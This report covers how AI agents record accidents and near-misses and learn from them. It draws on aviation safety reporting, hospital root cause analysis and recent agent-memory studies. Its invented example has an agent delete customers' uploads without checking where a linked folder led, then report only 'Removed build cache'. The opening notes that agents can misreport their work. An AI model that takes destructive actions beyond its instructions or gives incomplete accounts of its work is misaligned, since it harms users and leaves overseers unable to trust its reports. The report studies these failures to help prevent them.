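Both accidents made the news because they were severe, so we cannot infer from them how often agents misreport their work. But they show why an agent's account should go into the record as a claim, alongside evidence from other sources. Vanlightly recommends getting that evidence through journaling, a database technique in which software logs every operation before carrying it out. If the journal is outside the agent's control, a mistaken agent cannot leave anything out of it.

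### A format for event records

Ezell and colleagues divide the data that investigators need into three groups. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including prompts, web pages, reasoning text and actions. System documentation identifies the exact versions of the model and software and any recent changes to them. Tool information covers what the agent could do with each tool, how it got access, which errors occurred, and the tool's state before, during and after the event. A command log alone would not show that the supposed cache was a link.

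The format below has fields for these needs and a few more for judging near-misses. The entries add details to the invented example. Each record would also include an identifier, the software versions and the agent's permissions.

| Field | Complaint | Near-miss | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of event, time noticed | March 3, at once | March 10, at once | March 17 at 14:05, noticed at 16:30 |
| How it came to light | User's message | Denied permission | Website errors, then customers' emails |
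| Instruction | "Sort the project files" | "Clear out finished projects" | "Free up disk space" |
| Exact action | None yet | `rm -rf /shared/projects` | `rm -rf build/cache/*` |
| State before and after | No change | Folder read-only, no change | `build/cache` a link to customers' uploads; uploads gone |
| Checks the agent made | None yet | Listed the folder | Measured its size; did not look for a link or ask the user |
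| Agent's account (a claim) | "I will ask before deleting" | "Could not remove folder, continuing" | "Removed build cache" |
| Other evidence | Transcript | Permission log | File listing, backup, website errors |
| Actual result | No damage | No damage | Six hours of uploads lost, the rest restored |
| Worst plausible result | Loss of files the user needed | Loss of the shared folder | Loss of all uploads |
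| What prevented worse | User spoke up early | A permission set for another reason | Backup from 08:05 |
| Still unknown | Whether the request covers temporary files | Whether anyone still uses the folder | Whether the request of March 3 was in the context |

The exact command matters because a summary such as "deleted the cache folder" would not show why the uploads were deleted. On Linux, `rm -rf build/cache` would have removed only the link and left the uploads alone. The command that ran was `rm -rf build/cache/*`, which deleted the files the link pointed to.

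The row for unknowns is there because a later reader may take an empty field to mean "no". *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a public catalog of 487 events involving agents. The catalog's labels also allow for missing information, and a second person checked every record for completeness and correctness.

The format has no field for the cause, because the first person to record it may get it wrong, and later readers should be able to distinguish what happened from what somebody concluded. Software can fill in most of the fields, but the worst plausible result requires judgment, and a person should assess it at least for irreversible actions.

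Full activity logs may contain customers' names or confidential instructions, so Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include only redacted or non-sensitive parts. Developers would keep the complete logs for investigators who need them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that collecting this data does not in itself produce learning or reduce risk.

### How aviation collects near-misses

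Often only the crew knows about a near-miss on a flight. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, after its crew misunderstood their air traffic control clearance. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Since 1976, pilots, controllers and other aviation workers have used the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to report unsafe situations, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because people were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA's analysts can call a reporter for more details, and they remove identifying information before adding the report to the database.

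The FAA also generally does not fine people or suspend their certificates for a violation they reported to ASRS within ten days. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people with a recent record of violations.

Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can reveal kinds of danger, but they don't reliably measure how common those dangers are. Twenty reports about a confusing runway sign show that the sign confuses pilots and set a minimum for how often this happens. But a rise to 40 reports might only mean that more pilots decided to write. NASA also does not verify the reported events.

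Public collections of agent accidents also cannot show how often agents cause harm. Kumar and colleagues' catalog has 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and 81 of these events (24%) caused actual harm. They explain that this share depends on what the catalog collects and does not measure the risk of using agents. A company has better data on its own agents because the harness can log every action, including the uneventful ones. The company can calculate what share of attempted deletions the permissions blocked, whereas ASRS cannot calculate a similar rate for confusing signs.

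The employee who told the agent to free disk space might need similar protection. Confidentiality is difficult because the instruction, file path and time that make a record useful often identify the person. A company could have a separate team hold the full logs, and it could promise not to punish honest mistakes. Such arrangements hardly exist between companies. Ezell and colleagues found that public AI incident databases rely on news and voluntary submissions and lack detailed logs. They also found no dedicated, secure system for sharing such data.

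### When a near-miss looks like a success

Learning about a near-miss can make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive through bad weather that could damage it. Participants who learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended well were more willing to drive than those without this information, although both groups had the same estimate of the odds of damage. The paper concludes that near-misses make the same odds feel less dangerous.

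A good outcome can be evidence of safety when nobody knows the odds of harm, but a few good outcomes are weak evidence. A careless habit that causes harm one time in ten will still produce five good results in a row 59% of the time.

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for a similar problem in real companies, using data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near-misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near-misses without clear warnings of serious danger. The study compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines cannot explain the result, though other changes during those years might.

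The blocked deletion of the shared folder also gave no clear warning of danger, so it is the kind of near-miss that the airlines did not learn from. Writing down the worst plausible result makes the danger obvious to a later reader. Both studies were about people and their organizations, so they don't establish whether a language model becomes bolder or more careful after reading such an entry.

An agent that stores only outcomes would probably make the same mistake as Dillon and Tinsley's participants, because its memory would not distinguish lucky runs from careful ones. Every near-miss that Rabinovich and colleagues counted had passed the benchmark's test, so a memory like ExpeL's, which shows the agent similar past successes, would have stored GPT-5-chat's 17 near-misses as examples to follow. A model that reviews the whole run might notice the skipped lookup, but it is more likely to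 if prompted to check for skipped steps as well as success.

The same thing could happen before the uploads are lost. Suppose the agent had already cleared ten real build caches without checking any of them for links. A memory that records only outcomes would contain ten successes, and the agent would have no reason to check the eleventh folder.

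## Finding the cause and writing the lesson

Once an event is on record, somebody has to work out why it happened. An agent that gets the cause wrong can remember a failure in detail and still repeat it.

### Retries that end in the same dead end

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 levels of six puzzle games, which the agents play by looking at screenshots and clicking. In one game, Bolt Unscrew, screws hold boards in place, and the player frees the boards by moving screws into a few empty holes. Moving a screw without freeing a board uses up a hole. Once every hole is full, the level is lost. The game stops accepting moves but doesn't announce the loss, so the player has to realize what has happened and press the restart button.

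The researchers took 24 failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, restarted the level each time and gave the agent five minutes to try again. They ran each retry with three kinds of memory:

- no memory of the failed attempt
- the history of the failed attempt
- a summary by the agent of what it had done, why it might have failed and what to try next

The researchers then repeated the experiment with six of the failures and three models, for a total of 126 retries. None completed the level. In 79% of retries, the agent ended in the same dead end it had reached minutes earlier. In the repeat experiment, agents without memory returned to the old dead end in 12 of 18 retries, compared with 16 for those with the history and 15 for those with a summary. These differences don't show that memory made the agents worse, because about half of the retries that the researchers ran a second time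 ended differently.

The summaries suggest why memory did not help. In all 24 from the main experiment, the agent blamed its own clicking or missing observations, with explanations such as "the click did not register". It never identified the full holes as the cause or proposed a different plan. In 15 summaries it told itself to resume the plan that had failed, which would make sense if the only problem were a missed click. The agent could not learn from an accurate list of moves while it believed the moves were fine.

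In some of these failures, the agent lacked the evidence it needed because its record was incomplete. Many of the histories ended before the screenshot that showed the final dead end, although earlier screenshots in several of them already showed full holes.

Telling the agent that it had failed also did little to keep it from failing again. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent 24 puzzle boards that could no longer be completed. Without a hint, it got back to a playable board in 8 cases. When one sentence in the instructions told it that the puzzle could no longer be completed, it did so in 23. But of the 45 runs that recovered after a hint, 34 went on to create another dead end.

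The researchers did not test retries with a correct diagnosis, so the claim that one would have helped is an inference. In the closest test, they gave the agent a card with each game's rules. The share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. An agent can know that a screw needs an empty hole and still not foresee that filling the last one ends the level. A lesson probably has to name the decision that loses the game as well as the rule behind it.

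A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had similar trouble on one level even though it could write and run code. In each of its first five attempts, it reached a dead end without removing any boards. It cleared the level on its eighth attempt. The one human player in the study made the same mistake once, changed the opening moves and cleared the level on the third attempt.

### Criticism of root cause analysis in hospitals

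Hospitals investigate serious accidents with a family of methods called root cause analysis. *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event* and similar studies describe how a team from several professions interviews the people involved, reviews documents and reconstructs events. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, introduced root cause analysis to healthcare in the mid-1990s. It is still widely used, but researchers have criticized both the causes that teams identify and the remedies they propose.

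Mira Solves, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Root Cause?* that many incidents do not have the single cause that the term "root cause" implies, and that remote causes matter as much as immediate ones. Even investigators who list several causes can still concentrate on the person nearest to the accident. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* analyzed 300 investigations from 56 Australian health services. About half of the incidents were problems with clinical processes and procedures, yet 47% of the contributing factors concerned the people who carried them out. The figures imply nearly five factors per investigation, so the investigators were not simply stopping at the first cause they found. For an agent, the equivalent finding would be that the model was careless, which doesn't identify anything specific to change.

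Remedies are often weak too. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites research by Kellogg and colleagues in which hospital investigations most often led to training and reminders of existing policy. Hospitals rarely redesigned the process, although redesign is more likely to produce lasting change. *Hospital managers' experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* cites the same research as finding that most proposed solutions were unlikely to prevent future mistakes. A line in a notes file that tells an agent to be careful when deleting files is much like a policy reminder. It is easy to write, which makes it tempting to close the investigation there.

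Follow-up is another gap. According to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, researchers have not rigorously studied whether root cause analysis works. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* notes continuing doubts about whether it prevents repeat accidents. Serious accidents are rare in any one hospital, so a year without a repeat is weak evidence that the remedy worked. Similarly, if an agent seldom meets a misleading link, a company could give too much weight to a period without a repeat.

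Patients and relatives may know things that are missing from staff accounts and medical records, according to the same study. Similarly, after the lost uploads, investigators might learn more from the employee who created the link than from the agent's log. The employee might explain, for example, that the main disk was full one weekend and the link was meant to last until Monday.

### One accident at three depths

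An investigator could explain the loss of the uploads at three depths, and each explanation leads to a different lesson.

| Where the investigator stops | Cause | Lesson | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command | The agent emptied `build/cache` | Do not empty `build/cache` on this server | The agent empties a folder behind another link |
| The missing check | The agent judged the folder by its name and size, without finding out where it led | Find a folder's real location before emptying it | The agent deletes an ordinary folder that holds the only copy of something |
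| The surroundings | A link to live data sat among build files, the agent had permission to delete uploads, and the latest backup was six hours old | Move the link, remove the permission and back up more often | The agent causes a similar accident on a server without these changes |

The lesson about the command is accurate but nearly useless, because somebody will probably remove that link the same day. The lesson about the missing check is the one an agent can use elsewhere. The lessons about the surroundings are mostly for people, since an agent usually can't change its own permissions or the backup schedule, and shouldn't be able to. If the company stores these lessons only in the agent's memory, people may never act on them.

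To test a proposed cause, an investigator can ask whether the uploads would have survived if only that had been different. They would have survived if the agent had looked up the folder's location and stopped, or if it had lacked permission to delete them. An hourly backup would have limited the loss to an hour's uploads, so the backup schedule explains the size of the harm but not the deletion. Several causes can pass this test, and an investigator who stops at the first one will miss the others.

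The event record doesn't show whether the user's earlier request to check before deleting anything was still in the agent's context at the moment of deletion. If compaction had removed it, the company should store such requests somewhere more durable. If the request was still there, the agent either overlooked it or decided that it didn't apply to temporary files, and storing it elsewhere would not help. The investigator needs the log of what was in the context to determine whether the request had been removed.

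### The parts of a usable lesson

A usable lesson has five parts, shown here for the missing check.

| Part | Entry for the lost uploads |
|---|---|
| Situation | You are about to empty a folder because its files look temporary |
| Action to avoid | Deleting the files on the strength of the folder's name or size |
| Safe alternative | Run `realpath` on the folder, which prints its actual location. If that is outside the project's build directory, stop and ask the user |
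| Limits | Removing only the link is safe for the files behind it. The check does not reveal other storage that someone has mounted at that location |
| Supporting evidence | Event record of March 17, with the command, the file listing and the backup log |

The agent has to be able to recognize the situation before it acts. "Before deleting customers' uploads" describes the accident correctly but would not have helped, because the agent didn't know that the files were uploads. The software also has to detect the situation to show the lesson at the right moment.

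The safe alternative matters because the user still wants the disk space. An agent that has only a prohibition may look for another method of freeing the space, and that method could be worse.

Stating a lesson's limits helps prevent an agent from applying a sound lesson in the wrong situation. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to do what a friend, Ronald, had requested by text. Ronald had asked for an Amazon order and a payment request on Venmo, but not for a reply. The agent had a stored lesson about answering contacts who ask for information by text, so it also sent Ronald a confirmation. The extra message made it fail a task it had completed in every run without memory.

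The lesson "Do not run `rm -rf build/cache/*`" would be too narrow. The agent could obey it and still delete some of the uploads with `rm -rf build/cache/thumbnails`, because that path leads through the same link. "Never delete anything that involves a link" would be too broad. JavaScript projects commonly keep downloaded packages in a folder full of links, and programmers often delete this folder and reinstall the packages. Deleting it removes the links without touching files elsewhere, so the rule would cause a false alarm during a routine repair.

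One accident gives little information about where the boundary should be, but other events can help. The shared folder that the agent tried to delete a week earlier was not a link, so the lesson about links would not have covered it. But in both cases the agent tried to delete files without making sure that nobody needed them. "Make sure nobody needs the files" is a better general principle, but it is harder to follow, because the agent can't run a command to find out whether a colleague still wants a folder. A company might keep both, using the general principle to guide judgment and the lesson about links as a specific check.

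### Past runs as examples to copy

A company could give the agent its raw records instead of written lessons. Records contain less interpretation, so there is less to get wrong. But language models tend to imitate whatever similar examples they see.

Xiong and colleagues studied this tendency in 2025. They found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of their work, *Smarter Memories, Stronger Agents*. They called this "experience-following". It saves effort when the stored run is good, but the agent also tends to copy any error in the run. If the software then stores the new run too, the next search can return two bad examples.

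The researchers tested three agents, which worked with electronic health records, autonomous driving and network security. Storing every run gave worse results than adding nothing to the memory. Strictly screening runs before storing them improved performance by 10% on average, and deleting stored runs that had repeatedly led to poor results improved it further.

Screening depends on recognizing bad runs, and the run that destroyed the uploads could easily be mistaken for a success. Deleting a bad run keeps the agent from imitating it but also removes the evidence for the lesson. The company can instead keep the record and stop the software from presenting it to the agent as an example.

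### How a deleted rule can return

Rules that a model infers from past runs have their own problem. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a faulty rule can outlast its own deletion, in a cycle that they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent has stored the rule "Folders named cache contain only temporary files":

1. The software puts the rule into the context when the agent has to clear disk space.
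2. The agent follows the rule and empties a cache folder without checking where it leads. This time the folder is a real cache, so nothing goes wrong.
3. The software stores the run as a success, and the same thing happens in several more tasks.
4. Somebody notices that the rule is unsafe and deletes it.
5. A model looks for lessons in the stored runs, finds a series of successful cleanups without a check, and writes the same rule again.

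The model in the last step can produce the old rule again without having it as input, because the records still contain the agent's behavior under that rule. To break the cycle, someone would also have to remove or annotate the affected runs, or reject the rule when it reappears.

The evidence that this happens in practice is limited. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as harmful if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of their six settings, rules were more likely to be flagged if the runs they were drawn from had involved a flagged rule, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since agents fail more often on them whatever rules they retrieve. The researchers also did not have the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the differences were, and they present the result as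 an association.

### Guidance for one task only

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is called Anti-Persistence. The system keeps past runs and their outcomes permanently but writes fresh guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. It can use past runs in four ways:

- It shows the runs to the agent without any added guidance.
- It extracts patterns of action from successful runs.
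- It writes a higher-level plan from successful runs.
- It writes warnings from failed runs, with a successful run for contrast if there is one.

To choose among these, the system normally looks up to ten similar past tasks and gives each option a score:

score = average reward + c√(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks the system found, and n is how many of them used the option. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus a small penalty if the system made an extra model call to write guidance. The average gives more weight to tasks that are more similar and more recent. The second term favors options that the system has rarely tried, and c, normally 0.5, sets how strongly. The system picks the option with the highest score, retrieves up to five suitable runs, and writes guidance if the option calls for it.

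Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example in which an agent must heat an egg and put it on a table. Warnings had been used in two of ten similar tasks and had an average reward of 0.65 after the penalty, so they scored 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, compared with 0.84 for the next-best option. In the failed runs, one agent had tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, another had put a potato on the table before heating it, and a third had searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view. The system turns these mistakes into three warnings, each with a reason and a correct action. After the task, it stores the new run and deletes the warnings.

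The main experiment compared this design with memories that stored runs, inferred rules, or both, and with older designs including Reflexion. It used three text-based simulations: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks before the final test on different tasks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

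| Model and test | Runs | Rules | Both | Reflexion | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
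| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 33.9 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence scored highest in seven of the nine settings and averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for stored runs and 49.0% for stored rules. With Gemma, it scored slightly below Reflexion on ALFWorld and below the memory with both runs and rules on ScienceWorld. Its lead with Llama on WebShop was only one point, which is within the variation between repeated experiments.

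Stored runs worked better than stored rules in seven settings, but in the ReasoningBank results, distilled lessons worked better than raw runs, so neither form of memory is always better. The model, the kind of task and the quality of the rules could all affect the comparison.

The most direct test of discarding guidance compared two versions of Anti-Persistence, one that discarded its guidance and one that stored it for later tasks. Discarding the guidance worked better in all four settings. With Llama on ALFWorld, the success rate was 54.7% when guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was stored. With Qwen, the stronger model in these tests, the gains from discarding were 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop.

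Discarding all guidance also loses the good rules. In a smaller experiment on 30 tasks with everyday apps, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen rules that another model, GPT-5.5, had prepared in advance. Qwen's success rate was 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. Correct rules helped far more than incorrect ones hurt, which is a reason to keep a rule once someone has confirmed that it is correct.

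Approval by another model may not be enough to establish this. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules before storage, the success rate of a memory made up of rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0% on WebShop. But adding screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Neither of these smaller experiments included a measure of uncertainty.

Anti-Persistence has a weakness for accident prevention that these tests do not measure. It wrote warnings from failed runs in only 14% to 29% of tasks, depending on the setting. When it extracted patterns or plans, it read only successful runs. An agent that usually clears disk space without trouble would build up good rewards for extracting patterns and plans, and might not read the record of the lost uploads before its next cleanup. Even when the system writes warnings, it uses the failures most similar to the task, which may not include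 the most serious one. A lesson from a severe accident therefore seems worth keeping permanently, if a person has confirmed the cause.

### Lessons linked to their evidence

Lee and colleagues instead use a system that keeps its lessons and also lets the agent check where they came from. They began with 355 failures by agents with various kinds of memory, all on tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three without memory. Another model compared the failed and successful runs and traced 52% of the failures to something in memory that the agent had followed. The most common problem was a wrong lesson, with 70 cases. In 45 cases the agent misused a lesson that applied, in 41 it used a sound lesson outside its scope, and in 28 it followed one lesson when a better one was available. The other 171 failures had no clear link to memory.

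One wrong lesson was that household tasks requiring the agent to look at an object under a lamp were complete once the lamp was on and the object was beside it. An agent following this lesson left a vase on the desk and declared the task done, but the simulation required it to hold the vase. The lesson contradicted the run it was drawn from, in which the lamp was already on and a pencil lay next to it, yet the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up.

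Their system, WikiTrace, is meant to let an agent catch such errors. It builds its memory from past runs in one pass:

1. A model reads a run and is told whether it succeeded or failed.
2. It writes a diagnosis with the key decisions and the observations that support it.
3. It writes up to three lessons, each stating what to do, when this applies and which run it came from.
4. The system links each lesson to the diagnosis and the complete run, and does not change any of them afterwards.

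When the agent starts a new task, it sees all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. It has instructions to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and to consult past runs when an action fails. The agent can search the files but can't edit them, which is in line with DeChant's proposal for records.

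Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, crafting in Minecraft and customer service. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. WikiTrace scored highest on all eight sets, but most of its gain over the agent without memory came from a few of them. The score rose from 56.3 to 81.3 on new crafting targets, but only from 86.8 to 88.2 in customer service, which is within the variation between trials. With a second model, on three of the task sets, WikiTrace scored 1.8 points higher than the lessons alone.

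An average score can hide new failures, so the researchers also measured two rates:

Gain = P(success with memory | the agent usually fails without it)

Regression = P(failure with memory | the agent usually succeeds without it)

Regression was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. Running the agent again without memory gave 9.7%, because agents sometimes fail by chance on tasks they can normally do. The judging model traced 13 regressions to wrong or out-of-scope lessons with WikiTrace and 26 with the lessons alone. WikiTrace's Gain was also higher, so it did not avoid new failures by ignoring its memory.

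In another experiment, which used crafting and science tasks, lessons from failed runs alone improved scores more than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both worked best. Lessons from failures were also riskier. They led to the highest Regression when used without access to the source runs, at 9.3% in crafting and 9.4% in science. With access, these rates fell to 7.1% and 8.9%. An accident memory consists largely of lessons from failures, so there is particular reason to keep the evidence attached to them.

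In the simulated text worlds, agents opened a past run in 22% of easy tasks and 44% of hard ones. Reading it changed their plan 43% of the time, most often by correcting a lesson. The advantage over having the lessons alone was 8.3 points when the plan changed, and 4.4 points when the past run only confirmed the plan or had no effect. Since the agents chose when to look, this difference may partly reflect the kinds of tasks that made them look. Reading past runs made each task about 17% more expensive.

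Evidence alone may not prevent a repeated mistake. In the puzzle experiments, agents with the history of their failed attempt returned to the same dead end at least as often as agents without it. They had only their own failure to learn from, often without its final screenshot, whereas WikiTrace gave its agents a written diagnosis and runs from other tasks, including successful ones for comparison. Likewise, a reference to the March 17 record would help little if the record did not show that the cache was a link.

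Lee and colleagues acknowledge that linking a lesson to its source does not verify the lesson, since the diagnosis may be wrong too. WikiTrace also shows the agent every lesson, so it doesn't have to find the right one. This was practical for lessons drawn from 38 to 54 past runs per benchmark, but a company with thousands of records would have to select which lessons to show.

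## Bringing the lesson to the agent when it is needed

A sound lesson helps only if the agent sees it before acting. The surrounding software can always keep the lesson in the agent's context, select it at the start of a task, or show it only when a trigger fires.

| Delivery | Example | What happens with the lesson about links | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the context | A rules file such as CLAUDE.md | The agent has it in every task, including those with nothing to delete | It can distract the agent when it doesn't apply |
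| Selected at the start of a task | ReasoningBank | The software looks for lessons that match the user's request | The request may not reveal the risk |
| Shown when a trigger fires | Instructions that load when the agent opens certain files | The software shows it when the agent is about to delete files | The agent never sees it if the trigger misses the case |

In the invented example, a search based on "Free up disk space" would probably find the lesson from the lost uploads. But suppose the user asks the agent to repair a failing build, and an hour later the disk fills up and the agent decides to clear it. The search at the start of the task would have returned lessons about builds. Displaying the lesson constantly would cover this case, as would showing it whenever the agent tries to run a delete command.

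### NASA's lessons database

Many organizations store lessons and expect people to look them up. NASA set up its Lessons Learned Information System on paper in 1992 and moved it to an online database in 1994. The agency required managers to share lessons through the database, but only 23% of those in a government survey had ever entered one, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). Managers also found the database hard to sift through.

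A decade later, little had improved. For its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), the NASA Office of Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 science and space flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Twelve had contributed lessons to the database and sixteen had used it, but only six of those sixteen called it useful. One manager found nothing useful, but added that "we were able to say that we had checked this box". Some managers said that their projects were too unusual for other projects' lessons to apply, while others could not find anything about the problems they faced.

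The database cost $782,000 in fiscal year 2011, and the Inspector General questioned whether the money was well spent. NASA's chief engineer thought it was, citing monthly usage figures. The survey covered use and usefulness, so it does not show how many projects repeated an accident already in the database.

In its 2002 and 2005 rules, NASA told managers to record lessons throughout a project, but from 2007 it required them to do so only at the end. By then a project might have had several managers, and the last one might not know what had gone wrong in the early years. Six of NASA's ten centers also did not cross-reference lessons to their engineering standards, so an engineer could read a standard without learning about a related accident.

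In 2002 a NASA team drafted a plan that included redesigning the database to give project members key information when they were making a critical decision. NASA never finalized the plan.

An agent can search a database in seconds, but it still has to decide to look. The healthcare agents in CHI-Bench left most of their required policies unopened. A company that stores its lessons in a folder and tells the agent to consult them when necessary could have the same problem as NASA.

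### When lessons get in the way

Putting every lesson in the context ensures that the agent has the ones it needs, but it then has to judge at each step which lessons apply. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, found that this can do more harm than good. They studied lessons about recovering from failures. Advice to broaden a search, for example, helps an agent that keeps finding nothing relevant but can mislead one that has already found what it needs.

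Researchers tested an agent in WebShop, a simulated online store where the reward is highest when the agent buys a product that meets all of the customer's requirements. The agent used ACE, a system that keeps a playbook of lessons in the context. After learning from 50 tasks, it earned an average reward of 0.335 on 50 others. When the researchers removed the lessons about failures from the playbook, the average rose to 0.391. In one run with the failure lessons included, the agent found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

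Removing the lessons also removes any help they give when a failure occurs, so Ji and colleagues ran a second test. They gave two versions of an agent the same fixed playbook of recovery lessons. Both received matching lessons when they ran into trouble, but one also had the complete playbook in its context throughout. The version with the complete playbook in context scored 0.296 on WebShop, compared with 0.364 for the other. On a test built from recorded website tasks, it completed 59.9% of each task, compared with 65.1%.

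The agent with the playbook always in view still did better on WebShop than an agent with no playbook, which scored 0.251. But the agent with the playbook also received lessons when it failed, so the test does not show whether keeping the playbook in view would have helped on its own.

Other evidence favors showing agents all the lessons in every task. In the WikiTrace experiments, agents that saw the lessons this way did better than agents without memory. How much a lesson distracts an agent probably depends on the model, the tasks and how the lesson is written.

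### How Sentry works

Sentry runs alongside an agent and keeps its playbook of recovery lessons outside the agent's context. It works in four stages:

1. **Detection.** At each step, Sentry examines the agent's current action and its five most recent rounds of reasoning, action and result. If the action has an invalid format, Sentry asks the agent for a corrected one. Otherwise, a model looks for failures of progress, such as repeating a search, and failures of reasoning, such as assuming a fact that the agent has not observed. When it finds one, it writes a diagnosis with the type of failure, more specific labels and the evidence.
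2. **Retrieval.** Sentry looks for lessons about the same type of failure that share at least one label with the diagnosis. It ranks them by the number of shared labels, puts newer lessons first in a tie, and shows the agent at most five. If no lesson shares a label, it uses the most recent ones for that type of failure. The agent also receives the diagnosis and some general advice.
3. **Verification.** After ten more rounds, a model judges whether the agent has stopped the failing behavior and resumed useful work. It cannot see the benchmark's score or whether the task eventually succeeded.
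4. **Admission.** If the agent has recovered, a model turns the episode into a new lesson, with a description of the situation and a principle for repairing it. If it has not recovered, Sentry stores nothing. It also stores nothing from simple format corrections.

One lesson from WebShop is to change part of the query if the same search returns the same irrelevant page. An agent without the playbook in its context reads that lesson only if it gets stuck in this way.

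### Guidance at the point of failure

Ji and colleagues measured the effect of this guidance at 200 moments when Sentry had detected a failure of progress or reasoning. They continued each run twice from the same point, once with Sentry's guidance and once without, and gave the agent no further help in either case. Within ten rounds, 60.5% of agents recovered with guidance, compared with 33.5% without it.

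The agent with guidance had a higher final score in 74 of the 200 pairs, a lower one in 25, and the same one in 101. The paired runs don't isolate the value of memory, because the agent received a diagnosis and general advice along with the stored lessons. The WebShop results are better evidence for the lessons themselves. Both agents there had the same detection and general advice, and the reward was 0.251 without a playbook and 0.364 with a fixed one.

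Sentry's results depend on interrupting the agent only when it needs help. When the researchers removed the check for whether help was needed, the agent received guidance at every scheduled point and its WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 earned by an agent without Sentry. In a separate comparison, reward was 0.33 with randomly chosen lessons and 0.50 with lessons that matched the diagnosis. With up to ten matching lessons, reward was 0.46, slightly lower than with up to five.

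Two members of the research team examined 200 excerpts from the runs and agreed with 86.0% of Sentry's decisions about whether to intervene and 81.8% of its verdicts on whether the agent had recovered. Some of the disputed verdicts may have let lessons from failed repairs into the playbook. Sentry also used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

Most of these experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. The researchers repeated two of the four benchmarks with the larger GPT-OSS-120B and again found large gains, but they tested no leading commercial model. A stronger model might be better at ignoring lessons that don't apply, or at escaping a loop without help.

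The failures were also failures to complete a task rather than accidents that caused harm. This difference affects the design because Sentry detects a pattern over several steps before guiding the next one. That is early enough for an agent stuck in a search loop, but a delete command can do all its damage in one step. The cleanup that destroyed the uploads also showed no symptoms, because the command was valid and it did free disk space.

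Even if Sentry had detected the loss, it might have stored nothing. It stores lessons only from failures that the agent recovers from, and the agent could not have recovered the last six hours of uploads. To prevent accidents, a company would have to make the trigger respond to a dangerous action before it runs and let the playbook include lessons from harms that nobody could undo.

### Weighing distraction against missed warnings

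Sentry's results favor triggers, but a trigger can fail to show a lesson when it is needed. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this risk outweighs the harm from distraction. Suppose a risky situation arises in 2% of tasks. A lesson that is always in the context does 0.3 units of harm in each of the other tasks, by distracting the agent and prompting unnecessary checks. A trigger shows the lesson in 80% of risky tasks and, as a false alarm, in 5% of the others, where it does the same 0.3 units of harm. For simplicity, assume the agent always avoids the accident if it sees the lesson.

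If preventing an accident is worth V units, the average benefit per task is:

constant display = 0.02 × V − 0.98 × 0.3

trigger = 0.02 × 0.8 × V − 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.3

| Value of preventing one accident | Constant display | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | −0.094 | 0.145 |
| 100 units | 1.71 | 1.59 |

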